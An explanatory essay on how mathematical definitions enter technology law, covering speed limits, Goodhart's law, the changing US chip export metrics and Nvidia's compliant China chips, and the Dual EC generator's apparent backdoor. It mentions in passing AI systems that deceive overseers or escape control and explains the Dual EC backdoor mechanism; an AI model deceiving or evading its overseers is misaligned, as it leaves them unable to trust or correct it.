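# What happens when mathematical definitions are written into technology regulation

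## How mathematical definitions enter law, and three ways they can go wrong

A law against dangerous driving can tell people to "drive safely" or to drive at most 50 km/h. Both have the same aim, but the speed limit replaces it with a mathematical definition, which is a formula, threshold or formal condition that decides whether a legal rule applies or whether someone has met it. Technology regulation contains many such definitions. The United States has used measures of computing power to decide which computers companies may export freely. The US Census Bureau has protected the confidentiality of census answers with a formal limit on what statistics can reveal about any one person. The European Union decides which AI models to watch most closely by the amount of arithmetic used to train them. Legislators have also begun to write about AI systems that deceive their overseers or escape human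 control, and formally defining those properties may seem like the natural next step. Earlier definitions are some of the best evidence of how well that would work.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a command such as "at most 50 km/h" a bright-line rule, because anyone can work out in advance how it applies. "Drive safely" is an open-ended standard, like the duty to take "reasonable care", because a judge or jury decides what it requires afterwards, by looking at what the driver did. The best-known economic account of the choice between rules and standards, Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), is based on this difference in timing. A legislature that writes a rule pays once, beforehand, to find out what speed is safe. Writing a standard saves that expense, but every driver then has to guess the safe speed and every court has to work it out afresh.

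Suppose that studying a road costs 100,000 euros, enforcing the resulting speed limit costs 50 euros a case, and arguing over whether driving was "safe" costs 2,000 euros a case. The limit saves 1,950 euros per case, so it becomes the cheaper law at the 52nd case. Rules are therefore better suited to conduct that is frequent and similar, and standards to conduct that is rare or varied. Kaplow added that people who can find out cheaply what the law requires are more likely to comply. On this account, speeding is close to ideal for a numerical limit. Training the most advanced AI models is less clearly suited to one, because few companies do it and the study behind the number soon goes out of date.

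Kaplow also distinguished timing from complexity. A rule can be complex, with a different limit for every vehicle and kind of weather, and a standard can be only two words long. Much of what people dislike about rules comes from their simplicity, and a legislature can fix some of that by writing a more detailed rule.

Rules can also be preferable for reasons other than cost. *The Deceptive Nature of Rules* argues that an authority that wants safe travel may do better by ordering drivers to stop at intersections than by ordering them to drive safely, even if the drivers share its goal, because drivers misjudge their own safety. But the order helps only if they also stop when they can see that stopping is pointless, so the authority has to present the rule as more binding than its purpose justifies in that particular case.

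### A speed law without a number

In the 1990s Montana tried the alternative, a statute that told drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper under the conditions", taking into account factors such as traffic, brakes, the weight of the vehicle and the view ahead. In March 1996 a patrol officer ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving a nearly new Camaro at 85 mph (137 km/h) on a dry and almost empty road, and a jury convicted him. In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court reversed the conviction and struck down that part of the statute as unconstitutionally vague.

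At oral argument, the Attorney General was asked what speed would have been lawful where Stanko was driving and replied, "I cannot give you a number". About 190 officers were on the road, each applying their own judgement without guidelines. The court objected that drivers had no fair notice of what would make them criminals, and that the statute left a basic policy question to individual officers, judges and juries. It also noted that the statute listed factors but gave them no weights, which a formula would have supplied. A reasonable speed on that road depended on sight distances and stopping distances, which highway engineers calculate but ordinary drivers and officers do not.

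Speed limits show the case for mathematical definitions at its strongest. Drivers can read the limit off a sign, the rule gives the same result for any two drivers at the same speed, and a radar gun settles most disputes cheaply. An official who dislikes a particular driver or company has less freedom to act on that dislike. Officers still have discretion over whom to stop, but a numerical limit makes the legislature debate how fast is too fast in public and in advance.

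*Stanko* is a weaker argument against standards in general. The court split four to three, as the Flathead Beacon's *The Legendary Montanabahn* (2015) recounts, and the majority said Montana could still prosecute reckless and careless driving, which are also open-ended offences. It objected to punishing drivers for speed alone without telling them what speed was illegal.

Montana's later law uses both forms. The Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (2023) sets limits of 80 mph on rural interstates and, on most other highways, 70 mph by day and 65 mph at night. Drivers must still be "careful and prudent" below those limits. The limits depend on further definitions. "Daytime" runs from half an hour before sunrise to half an hour after sunset, and the interstate limit drops to 65 mph inside an urbanised area of 50,000 people or more.

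### Four routes into law

A definition can enter law by several routes, and the route affects who can correct it and how fast.

A legislature can put a numerical threshold in the statute itself. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). Legislatures amend statutes slowly, so the Act lets the Commission change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

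An agency can put the number in a regulation, as the US government did with its export controls on computers. The agency can then revise the number without new legislation, which is important when the technology it measures keeps getting faster.

A standards body can write the definition. Its standard binds nobody until a law, contract or certification scheme requires it, and then it can bind a whole industry. A flawed random-number generator in a US cryptographic standard became a public concern in this way. The people who make a standard compulsory may be unable to check its mathematics.

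A statute may also stay vague while an agency picks a mathematical method to carry it out. US law required the Census Bureau to keep answers confidential, and for the 2020 census the Bureau chose differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of any published result. Congress never voted on that formula, so people can later dispute whether the statute allowed it.

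### Proxies, parameters and operations

A speed limit of 50 km/h involves two choices. The first is the proxy, speed, which can be measured and stands in for danger. The second is the parameter, 50. Any such pair will get some cases wrong. The limit is over-inclusive when it forbids 55 km/h on a straight, empty road at noon, and under-inclusive when it allows 50 km/h past a school in fog. Raising it to 60 reduces the first kind of error and increases the second. Only a better proxy or a second condition can reduce both, so disputes about the parameter are often really about the proxy.

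For AI models, regulators have many proxies to choose from. JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists scores on capability tests, revenue, number of users, type of use, model size and the total number of operations used in training. The last of these has become prominent in regulation.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. Engineers measure a chip's speed in operations per second and training compute as the total number of operations performed. If a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and training keeps it busy 40 per cent of the time, ten thousand of these chips together perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second. They pass a total of 10^25 after about 29 days, and five thousand chips would take 58 days. A rule about chip speed therefore applies to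 a piece of hardware regardless of who uses it, while a rule about training compute applies to a project even if its chips are slow.

Even specialists confuse total operations with operations per second. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary for clients, describes training compute as the "cumulative number of floating point operations per second", although the Act does not say "per second". Taken literally, that wording would make the threshold 10^25 operations per second, which would require ten billion of the chips in the example, all running at full speed.

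The same guidelines show how a parameter can change during drafting. The Commission thought it impractical to list everything a general-purpose model must be able to do, so it looked for a level of training compute that could serve as a proxy. Its working paper suggested 10^22 operations, according to a comparison of the drafts in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The final version, summarised in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, keeps the proxy but raises the parameter tenfold to 10^23, and also requires that the model can generate language, or images or video from text.

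### Goodhart's law

A proxy that works well when nobody is paying attention to it may stop working once a rule depends on it. This idea is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who gives his own account of it in *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had followed national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart said at a conference that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" under pressure for control. He meant this as an offhand remark, based on limited observation. The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern,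 1997), an anthropologist's essay on audit in British universities.

Suppose that 100 drivers use a road with a 50 km/h limit. Eighty drive at a steady 48 km/h and twenty at a steady 65. A hidden camera detects exactly those twenty, so its count measures fast driving accurately. The town then announces the camera and starts fining speeders. Fifteen of the fast drivers brake for the camera and speed up again afterwards. The count falls from twenty to five, but all twenty still drive at 65 over nearly the whole road.

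Goodhart pointed out that officials adapt too. Once they set a target, they want to show they have met it, so they may tolerate manipulation that lets them claim success. A town council that wants to report success, for example, has little reason to buy a second camera.

The braking drivers illustrate only one of four ways a proxy can fail. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a study of AI systems that reason about a world they are part of, takes these four from an earlier classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The drivers are an example of adversarial failure, in which people with their own aims produce the measured value. In a regressional failure, the proxy is merely imperfect, as when a team drafts basketball players by height alone and gets tall players who are not the best ones. In a causal failure, changing the measure has no effect on the goal, as when someone warms a thermometer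 to heat a room. In an extremal failure, conditions move outside the range in which the proxy and the goal went together. Regulators of technology have particular reason to worry about extremal failures, because ordinary technical progress can cause them without anyone trying to evade the rule.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. If sudden braking at the camera causes collisions, the town has the strong form. The measure can be written as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. If extreme values of G are more common than extreme discrepancies, a very high M still tends to indicate a high G, which *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes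 as the benign case. As extreme discrepancies become more common, they account for more of the very high scores, until a higher M among those scores carries no information about G or even goes with a lower G.

Earlier proofs assumed that the discrepancy was statistically independent of the goal, which is doubtful when people create the discrepancy on purpose. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption and finds that dependence does not change the nature of the effect where extreme values of both goal and discrepancy are rare. It also constructs a case with frequent extreme discrepancies in which over-optimisation occurs. These results fit legal thresholds only loosely, because they concern a score that someone pushes as high as possible. A threshold puts pressure on the cases near the line, since a driver gains nothing by passing the camera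 at 20 km/h instead of 48.

### Translation gap, gaming and interpretive dispute

Each of the cases that follow, from export controls to AI laws, raises three questions: what the definition missed, how people adapted to it, and what they then disagreed about.

The translation gap is the difference between what a law aims at and what its mathematical definition captures. It exists from the day the law takes effect, before anyone has changed their behavior in response. For example, a driver who passes a school in fog at a lawful 50 km/h is driving unsafely but within the speed limit, without having tried to exploit the rule.

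Gaming means changing the quantity a law measures, to escape or satisfy the definition, without serving the law's aim. A driver who brakes just for the camera is gaming the limit, while one who drives at 48 km/h all the way because of the fine is complying, as the town wanted. The camera can record the same speed for both, so evidence that people responded to a definition doesn't by itself show that they gamed it.

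An interpretive dispute is a disagreement about what the definition means, how to compute it or whether it is lawful. Numerical definitions prevent some of these disputes and create others. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to estimate training compute, one from the hardware and one from the size of the model, and calls for standardised methods. For a common type of model, the size-based estimate is about six operations per adjustable weight for each unit of training text. With 200 billion weights and 8 trillion units of text, that gives 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the developer trained the model for 30 days on the ten thousand chips described earlier, and assumed the same 40 per cent use, the hardware estimate is about 1.04 × 10^25, just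 over the threshold. Both calculations are reasonable, and the threshold does not determine which one counts.

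## Computer export controls: changing measures of computing power

A fast computer can simulate a nuclear explosion or forecast the weather, and a customs officer cannot tell from the machine how the buyer will use it. For decades, US export controls have therefore used speed as a proxy for danger. If a computer exceeds a set speed, a company needs a government licence to ship it to certain countries. Officials have rewritten the formula for speed several times since the early 1990s, sometimes because ordinary technical progress had made it outdated and sometimes because a manufacturer had designed a product to fall just below the threshold.

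### Composite Theoretical Performance

In the 1990s exporters had to calculate a machine's Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). They multiplied each processor's peak speed by an adjustment for word length, the number of binary digits (bits) in the numbers the processor handles. The adjustment was 1/3 + (word length)/96, so a 64-bit operation counted as 1, a 32-bit operation as 2/3 and a 16-bit operation as 1/2.

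The exporter then combined the processors:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

Here TP₁ is the adjusted speed of the fastest processor, and each C is a multiplier that discounts the speed of an additional processor because it is difficult to make processors work together. For processors that shared a memory, C was 0.75, so a computer with four processors of 1,000 MTOPS each was rated at 3,250 MTOPS. For processors joined only by data channels, C fell in steps from 0.75 to 0.30 as their number grew, and it could fall further if the channels carried less than 20 megabytes per second.

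The formula stayed in place while the thresholds rose. From 1996, companies could export computers rated at up to 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers, and up to 7,000 to civilian ones, without an individual licence in a group of countries that included China, Russia and India. By January 2002 the limit was 190,000. Ordinary computers kept reaching the old limits, and in 1999 Apple based a television advertisement on the fact that its new desktop, the Power Mac G4, was too fast to export freely to some countries.

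Officials also had to keep the numbers consistent with one another. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, described one case in which they failed. Its national-security controls began at 260 MTOPS until 1998, when officials raised the threshold to 2,000. A separate provision exempted controlled computers of up to 500 MTOPS from one kind of licence review. After 1998 the national-security controls no longer covered any computer that slow, but officials overlooked the 500 MTOPS limit each time they raised the main threshold.

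Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, objected in 1998 that the government had relaxed the limits without properly assessing what countries of concern could do with faster machines. In December 2000 they called the whole system ineffective because a buyer could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster faster than any machine the rules allowed. They also considered MTOPS an outdated measure of computer performance. Raising the threshold again would not have helped with either problem.

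### Adjusted Peak Performance

The Bureau replaced CTP in April 2006, after the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls, agreed on a new formula. The Bureau's main complaint was that CTP gave similar scores to machines of very different military value. Cheap mass-market processors had gained instructions that handle sound and video by operating on short numbers. CTP counted those operations and so overstated the scientific performance of such machines by up to a factor of two. It arguably also understated the performance of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once and which mattered more for national security. CTP was also hard to calculate.

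The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. For each processor, the exporter multiplies the number of these operations per clock cycle by the number of cycles per second, and then by a weight W:

APP = sum over all processors of (operations per cycle × clock rate × W)

The weighting factor W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. Multiplying a processor's speed by W gives a score in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second, and the control threshold was 0.75 WT. A computer with 500 processors, each running at 2 billion cycles per second and completing two 64-bit operations per cycle, has a raw speed of 2 trillion operations per second. It would score 0.6 WT with ordinary processors, which was below the threshold, but 1.8 WT with vector processors, which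 would have required an export licence for some destinations.

The Bureau of Industry and Security called the weight of 0.3 "a rough approximation" of how ordinary and vector machines compared across a range of applications. It chose the threshold of 0.75 partly because Chinese institutions had already used mass-market parts to build clusters that ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers, so a stricter limit would have restricted computing power China already had. For some lower thresholds, officials found a chip whose CTP matched the old limit, calculated its APP and rounded up. This converted the old limit of 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of an Intel 386 from the 1980s, to 0.00001 WT.

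The Bureau largely gave up on controlling clusters. Exporters do not calculate APP for processors joined by a local area network, so a buyer can network ordinary computers together without creating a machine with a controlled score. Since 1999 people had suggested measures that included the speed of memory or of the connections between processors, but the government rejected them because they raised problems of definition or required manufacturers to disclose more confidential data. Both speeds came back into the rules after 2022.

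APP's largest omission, which did not look like one in 2006, is arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits. The people who drafted the measure deliberately excluded this arithmetic as irrelevant, so a processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers scores zero, however fast it is. This made sense for simulating explosions or airflow, where small rounding errors can build up over billions of steps. But neural networks tolerate much less precise numbers, and a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers is far smaller than one for 64-bit numbers, so designers can fit many more on a chip. As AI grew, chip makers put most of their effort into arithmetic on these shorter numbers.

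Nvidia's A100, a data centre chip released in 2020, can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second in the matrix arithmetic that neural networks use. Its best rate for 64-bit operations is 19.5 trillion per second, and APP counts only those. This is an extremal failure in the classification of Goodhart failures described earlier. Nobody had to evade the formula, because the most valuable kind of computing shifted to lower-precision operations that APP does not count.

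### The October 2022 rule and the A800

In October 2022 the US government added a control on AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security stated in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that it aimed to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, including nuclear weapons development, and for surveillance. It repeatedly linked AI to military decisions, autonomous systems and the monitoring of citizens. APP stayed in force for computers, and the new test applied to individual chips.

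A chip fell under the main control if it met two conditions. Its processing performance, in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to be able to exchange data with chips other than ordinary working memory at a total of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions over all its connections.

The A100 met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its Nvidia chip-to-chip connections alone carry 600 GB/s. The second condition had a reasonable purpose, because training a large AI model requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results.

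Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 whose chip-to-chip connections carried 400 GB/s. It computed as fast as the A100 and still scored 4,992 on processing performance, but the control did not cover it because its connections were too slow to meet the other condition. Nvidia told Reuters in November 2022 that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. In 2023 the company did the same with the A100's successor, the H100, selling a version called the H800 with connections reduced from 900 to 400 GB/s.

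How much the lower transfer speed slows a Chinese developer's training depends on how the developer organises the work. Suppose each step of training takes 0.8 seconds of arithmetic and 0.2 seconds of exchanging data at 600 GB/s. At 400 GB/s the exchange takes 0.3 seconds, so the step takes 1.1 seconds instead of 1.0. If the chips exchange one batch of results while computing the next, most of that delay can disappear. The Chinese company DeepSeek overlapped communication with computation in a similar way when it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip to manage the traffic. This took a good deal of effort and some arithmetic speed was lost, but the model competed with the best American ones of the time.

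The A800 is not a clear case of gaming the rule. Nvidia reduced a quantity that the government had chosen to limit, and the reduction had some effect. Under a bright-line rule, whatever falls below the line is lawful, and Nvidia had no duty to guess at a stricter limit. But the government wanted to restrict the training of advanced AI, and the reduction made the chip only slightly less useful for that purpose. The rule covered only chips that exceeded both limits, so a manufacturer could avoid it by staying under whichever was easier.

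### Total processing performance and performance density

The government rewrote the test a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said it had learned that other chips could provide "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. The new rule removed the transfer rate from the test, so a high processing score alone was enough to bring a chip under control. The A800 and H800 were now covered.

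The measure of processing is now total processing performance (TPP). Its basic unit is the multiply-accumulate, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. This is the main operation in a neural network, and manufacturers by convention count it as two operations. For each processing unit on the chip,

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bit length of the inputs)

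and the exporter adds up the units. If the inputs differ in length, the longer one counts. The speed is the highest that is theoretically possible, whatever the chip achieves in practice. Many AI chips can also skip zeros in a table of numbers, and manufacturers like to advertise the doubled speed that results, but TPP uses the speed without this shortcut.

These details settled a dispute about how to calculate trillions of operations per second. Companies had told the Bureau of Industry and Security that there were several ways to do it and that the 2022 notes did not make clear enough which one to use. One commenter thought only a small group of specialists could understand the rule. The Bureau disagreed, but accepted that the calculation needed "clear, objective criteria".

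Multiplying by bit length prevents one easy trick. The A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, twice its 16-bit rate, and 624 × 8 is again 4,992. A manufacturer therefore gains nothing by reporting the speed for one format instead of the other. The three formulas give very different credit for the same operation:

| Length of the numbers | Credit in CTP | Credit in APP | Credit in TPP |
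|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 1 | 0.9 or 0.3 | 64 |
| 32 bits | 0.67 | 0 | 32 |
| 16 bits | 0.5 | 0 | 16 |
| 8 bits | 0.42 | 0 | 8 |

The units differ between columns, so only the proportions within a column matter. Officials in 2006 were mainly worried about scientific simulation and did not count operations on short numbers. By 2022 they were worried about AI, and the main thing they counted was operations on short numbers, which CTP's critics had thought inflated scores. Computing power has no single natural measure, so each formula depends on a judgement about which use is dangerous.

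The 2023 rule also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic circuits made with modern, non-planar transistors. The Bureau explained that without this second measure, a buyer could get around the limit by purchasing a larger number of smaller chips that were just as powerful when combined.

The rule applies its strictest controls to data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and also to those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, so its performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or 6.04. If Nvidia cut the design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664 and the same density, so the strictest controls would still apply. If it cut the design into four, each chip's TPP would be 1,248, too low for those controls, but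 the buyer would have to connect more chips to do the same work.

The Bureau created another tier below this one for somewhat weaker data-centre chips. It covers chips with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. A company could send these chips to China without an ordinary licence if it notified the Bureau first and the Bureau did not object within 25 days.

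Chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. The first condition depends on a company's intentions and advertising, which no formula measures. The limit still covered products that had little to do with the rule's purpose, such as Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games with a TPP of about 5,285. Nvidia then made a version for China with fewer working cores, the RTX 4090 D, which has a TPP of about 4,700.

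### The H20

Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China, the H20, fitted the new rule as closely as the A800 had fitted the old one. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. The lower tier began at 2,400, 1.4 per cent higher. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.91, below the limit of 3.2. The density is low because Nvidia used a very large chip and disabled much of its arithmetic hardware.

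| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Performance density | Chip-to-chip transfer (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 4,992 | 6.04 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800 (80 GB) | 312 | 4,992 | 6.04 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.91 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

For the A800, Nvidia kept the arithmetic speed and reduced the transfer rate. For the H20, it cut the arithmetic speed heavily and restored the full 900 GB/s transfer rate that the H800 had lost, because the rule no longer limited transfer rates. It also gave the H20 very fast memory, which no part of the test measured.

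Fast memory is valuable for running a trained AI model. To produce each word or piece of a word for a single user, a chip has to read nearly all of the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, from memory. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights occupies 70 gigabytes, which the H20 can read about 57 times a second. The H100 has 6.7 times the arithmetic speed, but its memory bandwidth is 3,350 GB/s, so it can read the weights only about 48 times a second. Arithmetic speed matters more when a chip serves many users at once, which favours the H100, but the H20, intended as a weak substitute for the H100, was better for some uses.

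The translation gap came from both Nvidia's chip design and a change in how people used AI. The 2023 rule targeted chips for training large models. From late 2024, developers increasingly improved answers by having models write out long chains of reasoning, which requires a lot of the kind of work the H20 did well.

US officials had warned that they would not treat the published test as final. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, said that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line to enable AI in China, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The government did not control the H20 until April 2025, when it informed Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, transfer rate or a combination of the two. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for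 stock and orders it could no longer use.

The H20, with a TPP of 2,368, still fell below the published thresholds for TPP and density, which had not changed. The Bureau can impose a licence requirement on a company by notifying it directly, and in this case it used a comparison with an existing product instead of a general formula. This restricted the chip sooner than a new rule would have, but a company could no longer tell from the published test what it was allowed to sell. A few months later the government reversed its position again. Nvidia said in July 2025 that officials had promised to grant licences for the H20, and in August it agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales.

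### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security made it easier to get a licence to export much faster chips to China. Applications to export advanced chips there had faced a presumption of denial. Under the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review an application case by case when the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The older limits still determine whether an exporter needs a licence, and the new ones affect only how officials treat the application.

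Nvidia's H200 qualifies easily. It performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832, and its memory bandwidth is 4,800 GB/s. By TPP, the government's measure, it is 6.7 times as powerful as the H20, which had required a licence the previous April. The threshold changed because of a new policy on selling to China, not a discovery about chips.

The rule mentions the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and its limits appear to be based on these products. The MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 20,918, 0.4 per cent below the limit of 21,000. The Bureau gave no technical reason for choosing that limit.

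A tariff announced in the same month is a clearer example of the practice, because its two numerical bands identify particular products and do not measure danger. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, one band covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s, which includes the H200. The other covers chips with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and a bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s, which includes the MI325X at 6,000. A chip with a TPP of 19,000 would fall between the bands and would not be subject to this tariff. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* notes that the government's own fact sheet described the tariff as applying to the H200 and MI325X.

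The Bureau applied lessons from the A800 and H20 in the January rule. The rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when it was published, which excludes a new chip built for the Chinese market. Applicants must explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The definition of memory bandwidth also closes a possible loophole by including any link between the chip and its memory that a company leaves out of the chip's transfer rate.

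The Bureau of Industry and Security also limited quantity. The total TPP of a product shipped to China may not exceed half the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers for use in the United States. A limit on each chip does not stop a buyer from acquiring many chips, which was the auditors' objection to MTOPS in 2000.

### Renting the computer instead of buying it

All of these measures applied to shipped hardware, so a Chinese company could avoid them by using chips in another country over the internet. Wiley Rein, a law firm, traces this gap in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* to an official opinion of January 2009, in which the Bureau concluded that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. The Bureau repeated that view in 2014. During the 2023 revision, a commenter warned that China could move its work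 to computers elsewhere, and the Bureau replied that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do.

By then regulators had begun to extend TPP from individual chips to whole stocks of computing power. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have allowed many countries about 790 million TPP each through 2027, the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100 chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

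In early November 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) described renting abroad and buying cards that complied with the limits as China's two routes to Nvidia's computing power. Supply through both was running short, and the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's newer B300 chips had reached 2.8 million dollars. Smugglers trade in chips that exceed the threshold, so improving the formula would not stop them.

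Later that month the government extended its controls to remote use. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping hardware. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China or certain other countries. It takes 758 H200 chips to exceed that threshold.

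An operator could try to stay below the 12 million threshold by dividing a Chinese customer's work between buildings. The rule therefore adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance their workloads and copy data so that they function as one. CTP had a similar problem with processors in the 1990s, which APP avoided by ignoring local networks. The new rule has to define when buildings in different cities count as one computer. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider sending the Bureau comments on both the threshold and the method of adding sites together.

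In addition to the threshold, the rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the chips might be sent on to China. Qualifying American-owned buyers are exempt. A week after the rule took effect, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) covered a report that Nvidia had told server makers such as Dell and Supermicro to suspend deliveries to four of those countries. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The government also made claims about whether their earlier arrangements were lawful. Morrison Foerster considers these claims open to challenge because the Bureau had said for years that cloud computing was outside its rules.

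## Cryptographic standards: a flawed random-number generator and a disputed security level

The numbers in a cryptographic standard are harder to judge than a chip's speed, which is on its data sheet, where anyone could see how closely the A800 and H20 fitted the export rules. Most people who depend on a cryptographic standard have to trust whoever chose its numbers. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) usually chooses them. Federal agencies have to follow NIST's cryptographic standards, companies that sell to those agencies need certified products, and many other companies and countries adopt the standards by choice.

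Two of NIST's standards have led to long disputes over numbers. One contained a random-number generator with two unexplained constants, which probably allowed the US National Security Agency (NSA) to predict its output. The other contains an encryption method whose official strength depends on how one measures the effort needed to break it.

### What a random-bit generator has to guarantee

Encryption needs keys that nobody can guess. To make them, a computer gathers a small amount of real randomness, called a seed, from unpredictable physical events, and an algorithm stretches the seed into as many bits as needed. The algorithm is deterministic, so anyone who learns its internal state can reproduce all its later output.

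The output therefore has to look random to anyone who does not know the seed, and seeing part of it must not help anyone predict the rest. The second requirement is essential because computers publish some of their random numbers. When a browser opens a secure connection to a website, each side sends the other random values unencrypted, then uses the same generator to produce its secret keys.

In June 2006 NIST published Special Publication 800-90, which approved four random-number generators. Three used standard scrambling methods. The fourth, Dual EC, used elliptic curves and was up to a thousand times slower.

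### How Dual EC works

In cryptography, an elliptic curve is a set of points (x, y) whose coordinates are whole numbers that satisfy a fixed equation. A rule for adding two points gives a third point on the same curve, so a computer can add s copies of a point Q together to get another point, written sQ. Calculating sQ is fast even when s has 77 digits, but nobody knows a practical way to find s from Q and sQ.

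Dual EC has two fixed points, P and Q, and a secret state s, which is a 256-bit number. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe the basic step, in which x( ) means the first coordinate of a point:

output = x(sQ), without its first 16 bits

next state = x(sP)

Each step produces 240 bits, or 30 bytes. An observer who recovers the point sQ from the output should still be unable to find s or the next state.

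But P and Q lie on the same curve, so some number d satisfies P = dQ. Nobody can find d if both points were picked at random, but someone who picked d first and calculated one point from the other already knows it. Suppose d is 7 and the state is 5. The output reveals 5Q, and multiplying that by 7 gives 35Q. Since P is 7Q, this is also 5P, and its first coordinate is the next state. Anyone who knows d can therefore calculate the next state and all later output without learning that the old state was 5.

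The 16 missing bits hardly slow this down. They have only 65,536 possible values, so the attacker tries them all and uses a little more output to see which one is right.

### Sixteen bits were too few to discard

The case for using such a slow generator was that its security rested on a well-studied mathematical problem. A presentation at a 2004 NIST workshop promised "increased assurance". Green (2013) explains in *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* that other cryptographers proved the generator's points are hard to distinguish from random points, if a standard assumption holds. But NIST offered no such proof for the bits the generator extracts from those points, and those bits are biased.

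The bias comes from the small truncation. Only about half of possible x values belong to a point on the curve. For any 240-bit output, there are 65,536 ways to fill in the missing bits, and about 32,768 of them give a valid x. The count varies between outputs, typically by about 128, or 0.4 per cent, so some outputs are slightly more likely than others. Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, reported the bias to NIST in March 2006, and two researchers in Eindhoven improved on the attack in May. Green puts an attacker's advantage in predicting the next bits at around 0.1 per cent, when it should be many orders of magnitude smaller.

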